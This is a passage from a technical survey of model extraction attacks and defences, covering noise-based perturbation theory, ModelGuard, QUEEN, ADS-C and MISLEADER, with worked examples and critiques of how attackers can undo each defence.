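Neither attacker averaged repeated answers, which would make the gradient estimates usable again but require more queries. *CREDIT* (2026), which adds normal noise to responses, offers some evidence that this is a serious drawback. When an attacker with a fixed query budget repeated each query more often, the copy's accuracy fell quickly, because fewer distinct queries remained. But an attacker can also average out noise without repeating queries, by fitting a model to many different noisy answers, as in the least-squares attack on Grana's service. Chandrasekaran,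 Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that an attacker can still learn from randomised answers, but needs more queries or gets a less accurate copy.

Attackers can also get around MeCo by using real images, as they can get around GraphRP by using real molecules. Wang, Shen and colleagues tested attacks that start from real data as well, and found that MeCo weakens the more the attacker's queries resemble the training images.

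## Independent, constant and correlated noise in responses

Fitting a model to many noisy answers removes the noise only if the errors in different answers are unrelated and so tend to cancel. A provider could choose errors that do not cancel. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) work out how much this hinders an attacker. They study functional copying through a prediction service, so their results apply directly to model extraction.

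### Measuring a defence by the best attack

The service answers each query xᵢ with f(xᵢ) + eᵢ. A defence is a rule for choosing the errors eᵢ, and the utility loss U is the average of their squares. The attacker chooses the queries and a learning method, and builds a copy f̂ from n answers. The privacy level of the defence is

PL = min over attacks, max over targets f, of E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²]

where x is a fresh query. In words, the attacker picks the attack that does best on its hardest target, and PL is the error that remains. Any defence can raise its privacy level by adding more noise, so the framework compares only defences with the same U.

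Most of the theorems assume that attackers and customers draw their queries at random from the same distribution, and that the service receives a whole batch of queries before answering any of them.

Wang and colleagues also ask whether an attacker gains anything by extracting the model instead of collecting real outcomes, which are also noisy. They call a defence potent if, as the attacker demands a more accurate copy, the number of queries needed grows without limit relative to the number of real outcomes needed. Independent noise of fixed variance is not potent because the attacker's error depends on the noise variance divided by the number of queries or outcomes. An answer with noise variance 0.01 therefore reduces the error as much as 100 real outcomes with variance 1, whatever accuracy the attacker wants.

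### Attackers who average nearby answers

A nearest-neighbour attacker predicts the answer to a new query by averaging the answers to the k most similar past queries. Suppose each query has d inputs between 0 and 1, and the target's outputs for two queries never differ by more than the distance between the queries. The table gives the copy's squared error for the best choice of k, leaving out constant factors.

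| Defence | Copy's squared error | With d = 2, U = 0.01, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most n^(−2/d) | 0.0001 |
| Independent normal noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) | 0.001 |
| Constant offset of +√U or −√U | U | 0.01 |

Under independent noise, the best k in the example is around 10. Averaging ten answers cuts the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.001. Averaging more would cut it further but bring in queries from farther away, where the target's output may differ. Under a constant offset, every answer is off by 0.1 and so is the average, so the squared error stays at 0.01 for any k and any number of queries.

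No defence with utility loss U can improve on this by more than a constant factor against a nearest-neighbour attacker. An attacker who sets k = 1 repeats the answer to the closest earlier query, and that answer has a squared error of about U.

The copy is therefore as accurate as the service under a constant offset, and ten times as accurate under independent noise. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) make this comparison for classifiers in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*. They plot the copy's accuracy against the service's and look for defences that keep the copy below the 45-degree line, where the two are equal.

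One theorem concerns a service that replaces its labels with coin flips in part of the input space. Suppose this part receives 40 per cent of the queries, so the service is right 80 per cent of the time. An attacker who also considers a model that gives the opposite labels there cannot use the answers to distinguish it from the target. Choosing between the two at random gives a copy that is right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 80 per cent, the same as the service.

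Xian and colleagues point out that the published results for BDPL, the defence that randomises labels near the decision boundary, approach this line. With 1,000 queries, the service was right about 90 per cent of the time and the copy about 62 per cent. With 20,000, both were close to 80 per cent. But the theorem does not cover linear classifiers protected in this way. Reversing the labels in a strip around the boundary produces a pattern that no linear classifier can have, so the attacker can rule that pattern out.

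### Removing a constant offset

A constant offset hides very little about any target, because the differences between answers stay exact. If the credit model from the first section added 0.1 to every answer, three queries would still give the exact weights, 2 and −1. Only the intercept would be wrong, at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

The attacker therefore lacks only the offset, and can calculate it from one true answer. The attacker can also estimate it from noisy real outcomes. If these scatter around the true answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, a hundred of them determine the offset to within about 0.05, which cuts the copy's squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0025. A hundred such outcomes would rarely be enough to train a good model from scratch. If the service returns probabilities, a single answer of 1.08 would show that the offset is positive, since probabilities cannot exceed 1.

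The theorem leaves out such attackers because it considers only nearest-neighbour methods, which never subtract anything. A provider that always adds 0.1 has no protection against an attacker who can use any method, because the attacker can subtract 0.1. Choosing the sign by a secret coin flip restores the error of 0.01, but only until the attacker obtains some outside information.

### Order Disguise

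With a constant offset, the attacker's error equals the utility loss. Wang and colleagues designed the Order Disguise defence to make the attacker's error larger. It targets an attacker who fits polynomials in a single input x. This attacker tries every degree up to a maximum q and chooses among them with an information criterion, which weighs the fit against a penalty for each extra coefficient. The provider's model is a polynomial of degree p.

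Once the provider has the whole batch of queries, the defence works as follows:

1. Choose a false degree k, at least p and less than q.
2. Compute xᵢᵏ for every query. Call this list of numbers e₁.
3. Fit e₁ as well as possible with powers of x lower than k, and keep what is left over. Call this list e₂.
4. Scale both lists to the same length and add them.
5. Scale the sum so that its average square is U, and add it to the true answers.

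No polynomial of degree below k can fit any part of e₂ on these queries. Both lists come from polynomials of degree k, so the perturbed answers lie exactly on a curve of that degree. If U is large enough to outweigh the penalty for extra coefficients, the attacker selects degree k, gets a perfect fit and recovers the wrong polynomial.

The copy can be less accurate than the service because U is an average over the queries in the batch, while the copy has to answer queries outside it. Suppose k = 10 and the queries follow a standard normal distribution. An error proportional to x¹⁰ has a square proportional to x²⁰, which averages about 655 million over all possible queries. About three-quarters of that average comes from queries above 4 or below −4, and only one query in 16,000 lies that far out. A batch of 100 will almost certainly contain none, and its average of x²⁰ is typically around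 5 million. If the provider scales the error to have an average square of U on the batch, its average square over all queries is therefore more than 100U.

The theorem gives a lower bound of order k^γ·U on the attacker's error, where γ depends on how quickly large queries become rare. For normally distributed queries, γ can be 2 and k can be 4 ln n, so the ratio of the attacker's error to the utility loss grows without limit as n increases.

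The extra error is concentrated on inputs that customers hardly ever send. An attacker could avoid most of it by limiting the copy's predictions to the range of the answers received. An attacker who knows the target is quadratic and fits only quadratics to a large batch will have an error of at most about U.

This result also depends on the assumption that attackers and customers query alike. If customers' queries are still normally distributed but the attacker sends 100 queries evenly spaced from −5 to 5, the x¹⁰ part of the error falls almost entirely on the outermost queries and is negligible where customers' queries lie. The e₂ part is spread more evenly. With k = 10, the copy's average squared error on customers' queries drops from more than 100U to roughly a third of U, so the copy is again more accurate than the service.

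Order Disguise also cannot protect a service that has to answer each query as it arrives, because e₂ depends on every query in the batch.

### Attackers whose method is unknown

When the provider does not know how the attacker will learn, the minimum in the definition of PL covers every possible method. Wang and colleagues then assume that the target is a Hölder function, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between two queries raised to the power α. The case α = 1 is the one already used for nearest neighbours. With independent noise of variance σ², the privacy level is of order

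(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d))

as long as σ² is not smaller than about n^(−2α/d), the order of the attacker's error without any defence. For α = 1 this is the nearest-neighbour rate again, so no other method improves on nearest neighbours by more than a constant factor. The same limit holds for any way of choosing the queries.

This limit applies to the hardest function in the class, and the provider's model may be much easier to copy. For example, a linear model with two weights and an intercept can belong to the same class. With 10,000 answers and σ² = 0.01, the earlier formula rσ²/n, with r = 3, gives an error of 0.000003 for the linear model, compared with 0.001 for the hardest function.

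A provider can also draw noise that is correlated from one response to the next. In long-range correlated noise, the correlation between two errors j positions apart falls off slowly, in proportion to j^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ in Order Disguise). The privacy level becomes

(σ²/n)^(2α/(2α+d)) + σ²n^(−γ)

The second term arises because the errors share a slowly changing component. When the attacker averages nearby queries, their positions in the sequence are scattered at random, and two errors at random positions have an average correlation of order n^(−γ). The average error therefore keeps a variance of about σ²n^(−γ), however many answers the attacker averages. Yang (2001), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent errors*, found the same pattern in ordinary regression. When the errors do not depend on the inputs, the estimate improves at the slower of two rates,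 one that depends only on the class of functions and one that depends on the correlation.

The table uses α = 1, d = 2 and σ² = 0.01, and again omits constant factors. The service's own squared error is 0.01 in every row with noise.

| Noise | Copy's squared error, n = 10,000 | Copy's squared error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Correlated, γ = 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
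| Correlated, γ = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Correlated, γ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |

Correlation makes a substantial difference only when it fades so slowly that the noise is almost a constant offset. For two inputs, Wang and colleagues classify correlated noise as potent whenever γ is below 0.5, but potency describes behaviour as the number of queries tends to infinity. At γ = 0.4, the extra term exceeds the ordinary error only after the attacker has sent about 10 billion queries.

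### Why the order of the answers matters

When the provider receives queries in a batch, it can choose which error to add to each answer. If the model has only one input variable, x, the provider can sort the queries by x and assign correlated errors in that order. Similar queries then receive similar errors, so averaging neighbouring answers removes much less of the noise.

*Nonparametric regression with long-range dependence* (Hall and Hart, 1990) gives the effect on accuracy when inputs are evenly spaced and errors are correlated along them. For a fixed noise variance, the squared error of the best estimate is of order n^(−2αγ/(2α+γ)). With α = 1, γ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.025, compared with about 0.012 when the errors follow a random order. The paper also shows that correlation does not slow learning if the correlations fade quickly enough to have a finite sum.

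A service that answers queries one at a time cannot sort them, because it has to choose each error before it sees later queries. It can only correlate the errors in order of arrival. If an attacker sends queries in random order, similar queries get nearly unrelated errors, and only the σ²n^(−γ) term remains. *How to overcome the curse of long-memory errors* (Efromovich, 1999) recommended random inputs to statisticians for the same reason.

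An attacker who controls the order of queries can also exploit the correlation. Suppose that errors j positions apart have a correlation of (1 + j)^(−0.1), and that the attacker knows the true answer to one query. By sending that query before each of the others, the attacker can measure its error and use it to predict the error in the next response. This removes 87 per cent of the noise variance but doubles the number of queries.

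### Simulated regressions

Wang and colleagues tested these defences on the quadratic function f(x) = (2x − 1)², with x between 0 and 1 and small values most common. The attacker sent between 20 and 500 queries, fitted polynomials and chose the degree with the Akaike information criterion. The utility loss was 0.25, and they ran each setting 100 times.

Without a defence, 20 queries were enough to copy the model perfectly. Independent noise helped little, and long-range correlated noise helped somewhat more. A constant offset and Order Disguise were the most effective, but only Order Disguise made the copy's error larger than the utility loss. Two other selection criteria gave very similar results.

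The utility loss in this test was too high for a useful service. The function averages 0.4 over these queries, and a service that always returned 0.4 would have a utility loss of only about 0.10. A second series, with 100 queries and utility losses from 0.01 to 1, included more realistic levels, and the defences ranked in the same order.

Another simulation used a linear model with 40 inputs, of which 15 had a weight of 3 and the rest had no effect. The attacker sent 50 queries and fitted the answers with LASSO and elastic net, regression methods that can set the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. The tailored defence, Misleading Variable Projection, moves the answers towards what a model with the wrong inputs would return. Of the five defences tested, it caused the largest error and the most mistakes about which inputs matter.

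In the text, this defence misleads the attacker into using irrelevant inputs, but in the algorithm it picks a random subset of the relevant inputs and makes the answers look as if only those mattered. Mistakes about which inputs matter are also a poor measure of a copy's quality in this simulation. The 15 relevant inputs form three groups, each with five almost identical inputs, so a copy can use one member of a group in place of another and predict nearly as well.

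### A hate-speech detector

For the experiment on real data, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on about 160,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. The attacker trained a small neural network on top of a public sentence-embedding model, using 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 queries from either the same collection of comments or a separate hate-speech data set.

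Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85 per cent accuracy. At an assumed price of one cent per query, an attacker could reach 90 per cent of the original's performance for about $10, or about $50 with queries from the other data set. Labelling the original training data at the same price would have cost more than $1,000.

Neither randomly shuffling the probabilities nor an earlier defence that makes confident answers less confident hindered the attacker much. Another earlier defence replaces uncertain answers with those of a deliberately bad model. It had a limited effect, especially when the attacker had many queries or used comments from the original collection.

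The new defence, Misleading Shift, worked far better. It finds the most common label in the batch, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that label's probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Copies trained on these answers labelled nearly every comment the same way. Their F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of "toxic" labels that are correct, was close to zero.

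With two labels, Misleading Shift is a constant offset in the log-odds. If most comments in the batch are normal and δ = 2, a comment with a 60 per cent chance of being toxic gets a score of 17 per cent. A copy that treats scores above 50 per cent as toxic will miss it, and so will any customer who uses the same cut-off. But the order of the scores does not change, so an attacker who lowers the cut-off to 12 per cent recovers the original labels. A few hundred hand-labelled comments, at the paper's price of a cent each, would be enough to estimate that cut-off.

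An attacker who can send two batches can remove the shift without any labels. If one batch is mostly normal comments and the other mostly toxic ones, the defence lowers the log-odds by δ in the first and raises them by δ in the second. When the same comment appears in both batches, the average of its two answers is its true log-odds, and half the difference between them is δ. The attacker can then correct every other answer exactly.

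## Bounds in bits and entropy, and their test on classifiers

Whether an attacker can undo a perturbation depends on how much the served answers still reveal about the true ones. Information theory measures this in bits. Its bounds also cover services that return only labels, for which Fisher information gives no usable result.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an unknown quantity is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. For parameters θ with a finite number of possible values,

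H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

where p(θ) is the probability that the attacker gave each value before sending any queries. With 2³⁰ equally likely candidates, the entropy is 30 bits. The mutual information between θ and a response Y is the average drop in entropy once the attacker has seen Y:

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y)

The mutual information between θ and the label Y equals H(Y) − H(Y | θ). If the service returns a fixed label for each query, θ determines the label, so the second term is zero and the information in the label is H(Y), the attacker's uncertainty about it beforehand. This is zero if the attacker could predict the label with certainty, and one bit if two labels were equally likely. Halving the interval around a secret threshold works so well because every label gives the attacker one bit.

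Unlike Fisher information, mutual information covers the whole range of possible values of θ and depends on the prior. The same response can therefore give many bits to an attacker new to the model and almost none to one who already has a similar model.

The number of bits learned also doesn't directly determine the error in the parameters. Suppose a weight is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 255. The best guess then has an average squared error of 5,461. Learning whether the weight is above 127 gives one bit and cuts the error to 1,365. Learning whether it is odd or even also gives one bit but hardly changes the error.

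### Counting bits for a million parameters

Measured in bits, the first section's counting bound is that n responses with K possible values each carry at most n log₂ K. Take a classifier with a million parameters of 8 bits each, and an attacker who considers every setting equally likely. The entropy of θ is 8 million bits. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so exact recovery requires at least

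8,000,000 / 3.32 ≈ 2.4 million queries

For each query an attacker falls short of this minimum, the best possible chance of success is divided by ten. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 2.4 million queries would have cost about $1,200.

More detailed responses lower the minimum number of queries. Ten probabilities rounded to two decimals carry at most about 42 bits if they still sum to one, which reduces the minimum to about 190,000 queries. Redundancy in the model makes less difference. An attacker who doesn't need to recover the order of 1,000 neurons in a hidden layer needs about 8,500 fewer bits, or 2,600 fewer labels.

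Functional copying can take far fewer queries, because the attacker doesn't need every bit of θ. If the provider stores the secret threshold from the earlier example with 32 bits, exact recovery takes 32 labels. Locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes only 6, and the copy then correctly labels at least 99 per cent of the queries it receives, if those are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The same happens with large networks. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier with more than 14 million parameters using 50,000 ten-class labels. These labels carry at most about 166,000 bits, or about a hundredth of a bit per parameter. The copy still classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent for the target. Both had started from the same public network, so the attacker already had much of the necessary knowledge.

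The copy gets harder to improve as it becomes more accurate. If an attacker can already predict 90 per cent of the labels on ordinary queries, the next label carries at most 0.79 bits on average.

### From labels to full probabilities

Counting gives a minimum number of queries but doesn't show how quickly a good learner improves. Zhao and Zhu (2024) work this out for three kinds of response in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. They study a student model learning from an undefended teacher, and the student is in the same position as a functional copier.

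The teacher assigns probabilities to A possible labels for each of S possible inputs. For each of n random inputs, it draws a label from these probabilities. The student sees the label alone, the label with its probability, or the probabilities of all labels. Zhao and Zhu measure the student's error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over inputs. The table gives the best achievable worst-case rates, omitting constant and logarithmic factors, and applies them to S = 1,000 and A = 10.

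| Response | Error | Error after 1 million queries | Queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label | √(SA/n) | 0.1 | 100 million |
| Sampled label with its probability | SA/n | 0.01 | 1 million |
| All probabilities | S/n | 0.001 | 100,000 |

A student who sees only labels has to estimate their probabilities from frequencies, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. If each label comes with its probability, the student learns that probability from one observation, and only the probabilities of unseen labels remain unknown. If the student sees the probabilities of all labels for each input, only those for unseen inputs remain unknown.

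The student must also use the extra information correctly. One natural way of adding the teacher's probabilities to the usual training loss makes the student converge to their squares, rescaled to sum to one. Probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, for example, become 94 and 6 per cent. Zhao and Zhu avoid this by matching the logarithms of the probabilities directly.

These rates assume that nothing learned about one input helps with another, whereas real models generalise. They also assume random inputs, but an attacker who can choose inputs and receives all the probabilities needs only S queries for a perfect copy, or 1,000 in the example. The advantage of probabilities over labels shrinks when the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one label for every input, as many image classifiers do, because a sampled label then reveals almost everything that the probabilities would.

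### Recovering the clean scores first

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard to perturb the scores that a classifier returns for each class. They assume an attacker who knows the defence, can run it on a private computer and can make unlimited queries. The attacker first estimates the clean scores Y from the perturbed scores Ŷ, then trains the copy on this estimate, Ỹ. This two-stage description covers every possible attack, because the scores that any finished copy gives on the attacker's queries can serve as Ỹ.

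ModelGuard is designed to make the error in Ỹ large within two limits that protect customers. The absolute changes to the scores in one response may add up to at most ε, and the top label must stay the same. Since the scores are probabilities, this sum can never exceed 2.

Tang and colleagues' first lemma links the error in the scores to the error in the parameters. If θ̃ denotes the copy's parameters and L the training loss,

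‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≥ (2/M) [L(Ỹ, Y) − L(Y, Y)]

The lemma assumes the loss is M-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved in parameter space. The loss is at its minimum at the true θ, so the gradient there is zero. Moving a distance r away can raise the loss by at most Mr²/2, so a copy with a much higher loss must lie far from θ. The lemma also requires the copy to have the same architecture as the target and to fit Ỹ exactly.

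The constant M can make this guarantee very weak. In the earlier two-weight network f(x) = v · max(0, wx), storing the weights as (200, 0.03) instead of (2, 3) does not change any answer, but it makes the loss curve about 3,000 times as steeply. The guaranteed squared parameter error is then about 3,000 times smaller for the same error in the scores. Tang and colleagues concede that neural networks may not satisfy the smoothness assumption, and they rely on experiments to study functional copying.

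### An entropy bound on the recovered scores

Their second lemma limits how well any attacker can recover the clean scores. For n queries and K classes,

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (nK/2πe) exp(2h(Y | Ŷ)/nK)

Here h is differential entropy, the version for continuous quantities. It uses natural logarithms and falls to minus infinity as a quantity becomes certain.

The proof starts from the best estimate of the clean scores, which is their average weighted by their probability given the observed response. Its squared error is the trace of the covariance matrix of Y given Ŷ. That trace is at least nK times the (nK)th root of the determinant, because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean. The normal distribution has the most entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so the determinant must be large when the entropy is high.

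For example, suppose a service rounds a single score to one decimal, and the true score is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 0.1. By the lemma, the squared error is at least 0.00059. The best estimate is the middle of the interval, which has a squared error of 0.00083, so the bound is about 70 per cent of the true minimum.

Since h(Y | Ŷ) = h(Y) − I(Y; Ŷ), the provider can raise the bound by lowering the mutual information between the clean and served scores.

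The lemma as stated has a flaw. The K scores in a response sum to one, so the last score follows from the others, which makes the differential entropy minus infinity and the bound zero. Leaving out one score per response and replacing K with K − 1 fixes this. No such fix exists once the attacker has requested more scores than the model has parameters, because the scores then depend on each other through θ. The joint entropy is again minus infinity, and the bound gives no protection. In the linear credit model, for instance, three exact answers determine the fourth. The lemma is therefore most useful for large networks, but applying it still requires calculating the entropy. Tang and colleagues do not calculate it and use the number of different responses served as a stand-in.

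### Two versions of ModelGuard

ModelGuard-W assumes a weak attacker, who trains on the scores as received. It moves as much probability as the two limits allow to the classes that the target model scores lowest. With ε = 1, clean scores of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 become roughly 0.50, 0 and 0.50, with the first class still slightly ahead. A copy trained on these scores would learn to give the second class zero probability.

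ModelGuard-S assumes the best possible attacker and replaces groups of similar scores with a single representative. For every label, the service keeps an ordered list of representative score vectors, which starts empty. It then handles each query as follows:

1. Compute the clean scores and go to the list for their top label.
2. If no vector on the list is within ε of the clean scores, add the clean scores to the end of the list.
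3. Return the first vector on the list that is within ε.

The attacker cannot tell which member of a group produced the response. The defence returns the first match rather than the nearest one, so a repeated query always gets the same answer. When Tang and colleagues sent the same images twice to a version that returned the nearest vector, additions to the list changed 2,335 of 50,000 responses. Where the response had changed, averaging the two answers cut the recovery error by about a third.

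However, the algorithm returns exact scores for any query that adds a vector to a list. A logistic regression with one input has only two parameters, and with ε = 1 the lists would hold one vector for each label. The first customer to obtain both labels would have two exact scores and could solve for both parameters. The provider could prevent this by filling the lists with its own queries before opening the service.

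### Attacks on ModelGuard and earlier defences

To test the defences, Tang and colleagues built an attack that approximates the best possible estimate of the clean scores. In the ideal Bayes attack, the attacker runs the defence on every possible set of clean scores and stores the results in a table. The attacker then averages all the clean scores that lead to the response received. No computer could build the full table, so the practical version, the partial Bayes attack, uses a million samples drawn from around the true scores. A real attacker wouldn't know where to draw those samples, so the test is harsher than reality in this respect. However, the incomplete table also makes the estimates less accurate.

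The partial Bayes attack defeated the earlier defences that perturb scores. Reverse sigmoid lowers high scores and raises low ones. Maximizing Angular Deviation chooses scores to push a copy's training as far as possible from the right direction, using a stand-in model to predict the effect. Adaptive Misinformation mixes in the output of a deliberately wrong model when the target's top score is low. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, copies trained on the scores as received reached 66 to 77 per cent accuracy under these defences. With the attack, they reached about 82.8 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent for an undefended target.

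Other similar defences include GRAD², which trains a simulated copy on the attacker's own queries. *DivQAT* (2025) argues that this works only if the attacker sends a large batch of queries. Wang and Luan also list noise transition matrices, a 2024 method that adds lightweight structured noise.

The main experiments covered four image datasets. The attacker's queries were either 50,000 images from other public datasets or 1,000 real images expanded with artificial ones. ModelGuard used ε = 1. The table gives the copied model's accuracy in per cent. Except in the fourth column, this is the highest accuracy that any tested attack achieved.

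| Data set | No defence | Service returns labels only | ModelGuard-W, scores used as received | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 75.2 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3 | 53.3 | 32.1 | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 85.6 | 85.4 |

ModelGuard-W protects very well against an attacker who uses its scores as returned, but it loses most of that protection when the attacker first recovers the clean scores. ModelGuard-S is much more robust to this recovery attack. With more representative vectors, both the recovered scores and the copied models became more accurate, as the entropy argument predicts.

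ModelGuard-S cannot protect a model better than a service that returns only labels, because it never changes the top label. An attacker can discard its scores and run the attack that worked best against the label-only service, which sent altered versions of every image and averaged the answers. On the three data sets where ModelGuard-S appears to do better, the copy's accuracy would then be 75.8, 61.2 and 86.2 per cent, as in the label column.

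ModelGuard-S provides more useful scores than a label-only service. Customers may want to use the scores to recognise unfamiliar images, which tend to have a lower top score. At ε = 0.75, the scores still ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one at least 80 per cent of the time, whereas labels alone do no better than chance.

### QUEEN's reversed gradients

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report a far larger effect in *QUEEN*. Their defence maps each query to a point on a plane, where training images of the same class form a cluster. It treats queries near the centre of a cluster as the most valuable to a copier because, in a test on handwritten digits, models trained on central images did better than those trained on peripheral ones. Each answered query covers a small disc of the cluster. Once the discs cover more than a set share of a class's central area, the service starts returning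 false scores.

The provider returns false scores to try to reverse the copy's training. With the usual loss, a copy that predicts p and receives scores y moves from p towards y. If the service returns 2p − y instead, the copy moves the same distance in the opposite direction. The provider doesn't know p, so it uses the average prediction of several small models trained in advance. If their average is 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, and the target gives 0.9 and 0.1, the service returns 0.3 and 0.7.

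In this example the top label changes, which QUEEN's method does not prevent. When 2p − y contains negative numbers, the service looks for the valid scores closest to it in direction, but does not require them to keep the top label. Queries outside the central area get a milder perturbation that keeps the label. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the served labels fell from 92.74 to 90.01 per cent.

Chen and colleagues ran the comparison in the next table themselves, with 50,000 natural images as queries. Figures are in per cent.

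| | No defence | Service returns labels only | ModelGuard-W | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, scores used as received | 87.42 | 83.78 | 74.88 | 10.00 |
| Copy, scores discarded | 83.78 | 83.78 | 83.78 | 81.17 |
| Copy, partial Bayes attack | 87.42 | 84.57 | 85.16 | 84.24 |
| Served accuracy | 92.74 | 92.74 | 92.74 | 90.01 |

Random guessing with ten classes would achieve 10 per cent. But the attacker can raise the copy's accuracy to 81 per cent by discarding the scores, and to 84 per cent by recovering them. Against its strongest attacker, QUEEN therefore lowers the copy's accuracy by 3.2 points and the accuracy customers receive by 2.7. The trade-off was better on Caltech256, where the best copy's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent and the accuracy customers received fell from 86.8 to 83.2.

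Chen and colleagues chose ModelGuard-W for the comparison because they considered it better than ModelGuard-S in most cases, but Tang and colleagues recommend ModelGuard-S against attackers who recover the scores. The attack that averages answers to altered images also reached only 65 per cent against an undefended CIFAR-10 model in the QUEEN experiments, compared with 88 per cent in Tang and colleagues' tests. QUEEN may therefore not have been tested against the best label-based attack.

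QUEEN also gives a formula for how many honest answers a provider can allow, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is here the copy's error and δ is a probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives 184 answers. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which shows that 184 random test cases are enough to measure a fixed model's error to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The inequality doesn't show that a copier with fewer answers must fail, so the formula doesn't guarantee protection.

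### The label-only limit

A defence that never changes the top label cannot protect a model better than returning only labels would, because the attacker can always discard the scores. This holds however tightly the defence bounds the information in the other scores.

The benefit of perturbing scores depends on the task. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on labels alone lowered the attacker's accuracy by 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CUB200. With 50,000 queries, an attacker has on average 5,000 labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10 classes, but only 250 for each of CUB200's 200 bird species. Perturbing the scores can therefore be worthwhile when there are many classes and the attacker has few queries.

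*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) shows the limit most clearly. It starts from a method for language models that uses two slightly different versions of a small stand-in model to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy. Applied directly to classifiers, this method often changed the top label and harmed the service at least as much as the copy. ADS-C therefore calculates, for each query, the largest perturbation strength that safely preserves the top label. If the runner-up trails by 2 in log-probability and the perturbation would close the gap by 4 per unit of strength, the two labels would tie at a strength of 0.5, so ADS-C stops at 0.49.

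The top label provably stays the same for every query, so the service's accuracy does not change. The perturbation is fixed for each input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The table gives the copies' accuracy, in per cent, after 50,000 queries with images from the target's training set.

| Data set | Scores, no defence | Scores, ADS-C | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44 | 51.80 | 81.55 |
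| CIFAR-100 | 47.34 | 29.95 | 47.01 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained on the scores lost 30 points, but could avoid that loss by ignoring them. Even without a defence, the scores were hardly more useful than the labels, because the target typically gave all classes except the predicted one a combined probability of less than one in a million.

Ullah and Khojasteh correctly conclude that ADS-C reverses the incentive to train on scores, but the attacker can respond by deleting the column of scores from the data. Customers who use the probabilities to assess risk still get distorted ones.

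To go below the limit, a provider has to serve some wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the effect by lifting the safety cap for a random tenth of inputs. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the service's accuracy by 6.4 points and the label-only copy's from 47.0 to 38.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the service's accuracy by 7.9 points and the copy's from 81.6 to 73.1 per cent. The copy lost only slightly more accuracy than the service did. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests label-only attacks on graph networks whose operators flip 10 per cent of predictions. The paper's own attack remained the most successful of those tested, and the flips made the service less accurate.

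### Serving a different model

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target model instead of perturbing its scores. The provider trains three networks with different architectures to agree with the target on its training images. At the same time, it trains each network against a simulated copier, which learns from distorted versions of those images, adjusting the network's answers to make the copier fail. The service returns the average of the three networks' probabilities.

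Cheng and colleagues ran the same two attacks used to test MeCo (DFME on probabilities and DFMS-HL on labels), with the same numbers of artificial queries. The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent for the ResNet-18 architecture.

| Data set | Attack | No defence | MeCo | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 87.4 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL | 84.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 58.7 | 29.6 | 15.3 |
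| CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL | 72.6 | 59.3 | 55.8 |

MISLEADER lowers the copy's accuracy by 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100 when the attacker picks the better method. Customers lose no accuracy. The three networks together classified 95.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.9 per cent for the original, because averaging several models tends to cancel their individual mistakes.

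This doesn't violate the label-only limit, because the new service can give different labels from the original on artificial images while remaining accurate on real ones. An attacker who has real images should therefore do better, as with MeCo. Cheng and colleagues tested such an attack and report that MISLEADER beat the other defences, often by more than 5 points.

One theorem behind MISLEADER shows that a copy's average error on real images can differ from its error on artificial ones by at most a multiple of the distance between the two kinds of image. A large distance therefore allows a large difference but does not force one, so the theory does not guarantee a minimum error for the attacker. Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

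## Language models: recovered layers and training on outputs

A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose labels are the possible next tokens, often around 100,000 of them. The bounds in the previous section therefore apply to it in principle. But the scores it gives tokens have a structure that exposes some of its parameters, and the attackers who worry providers most collect generated text rather than scores.

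### Recovering the final layer

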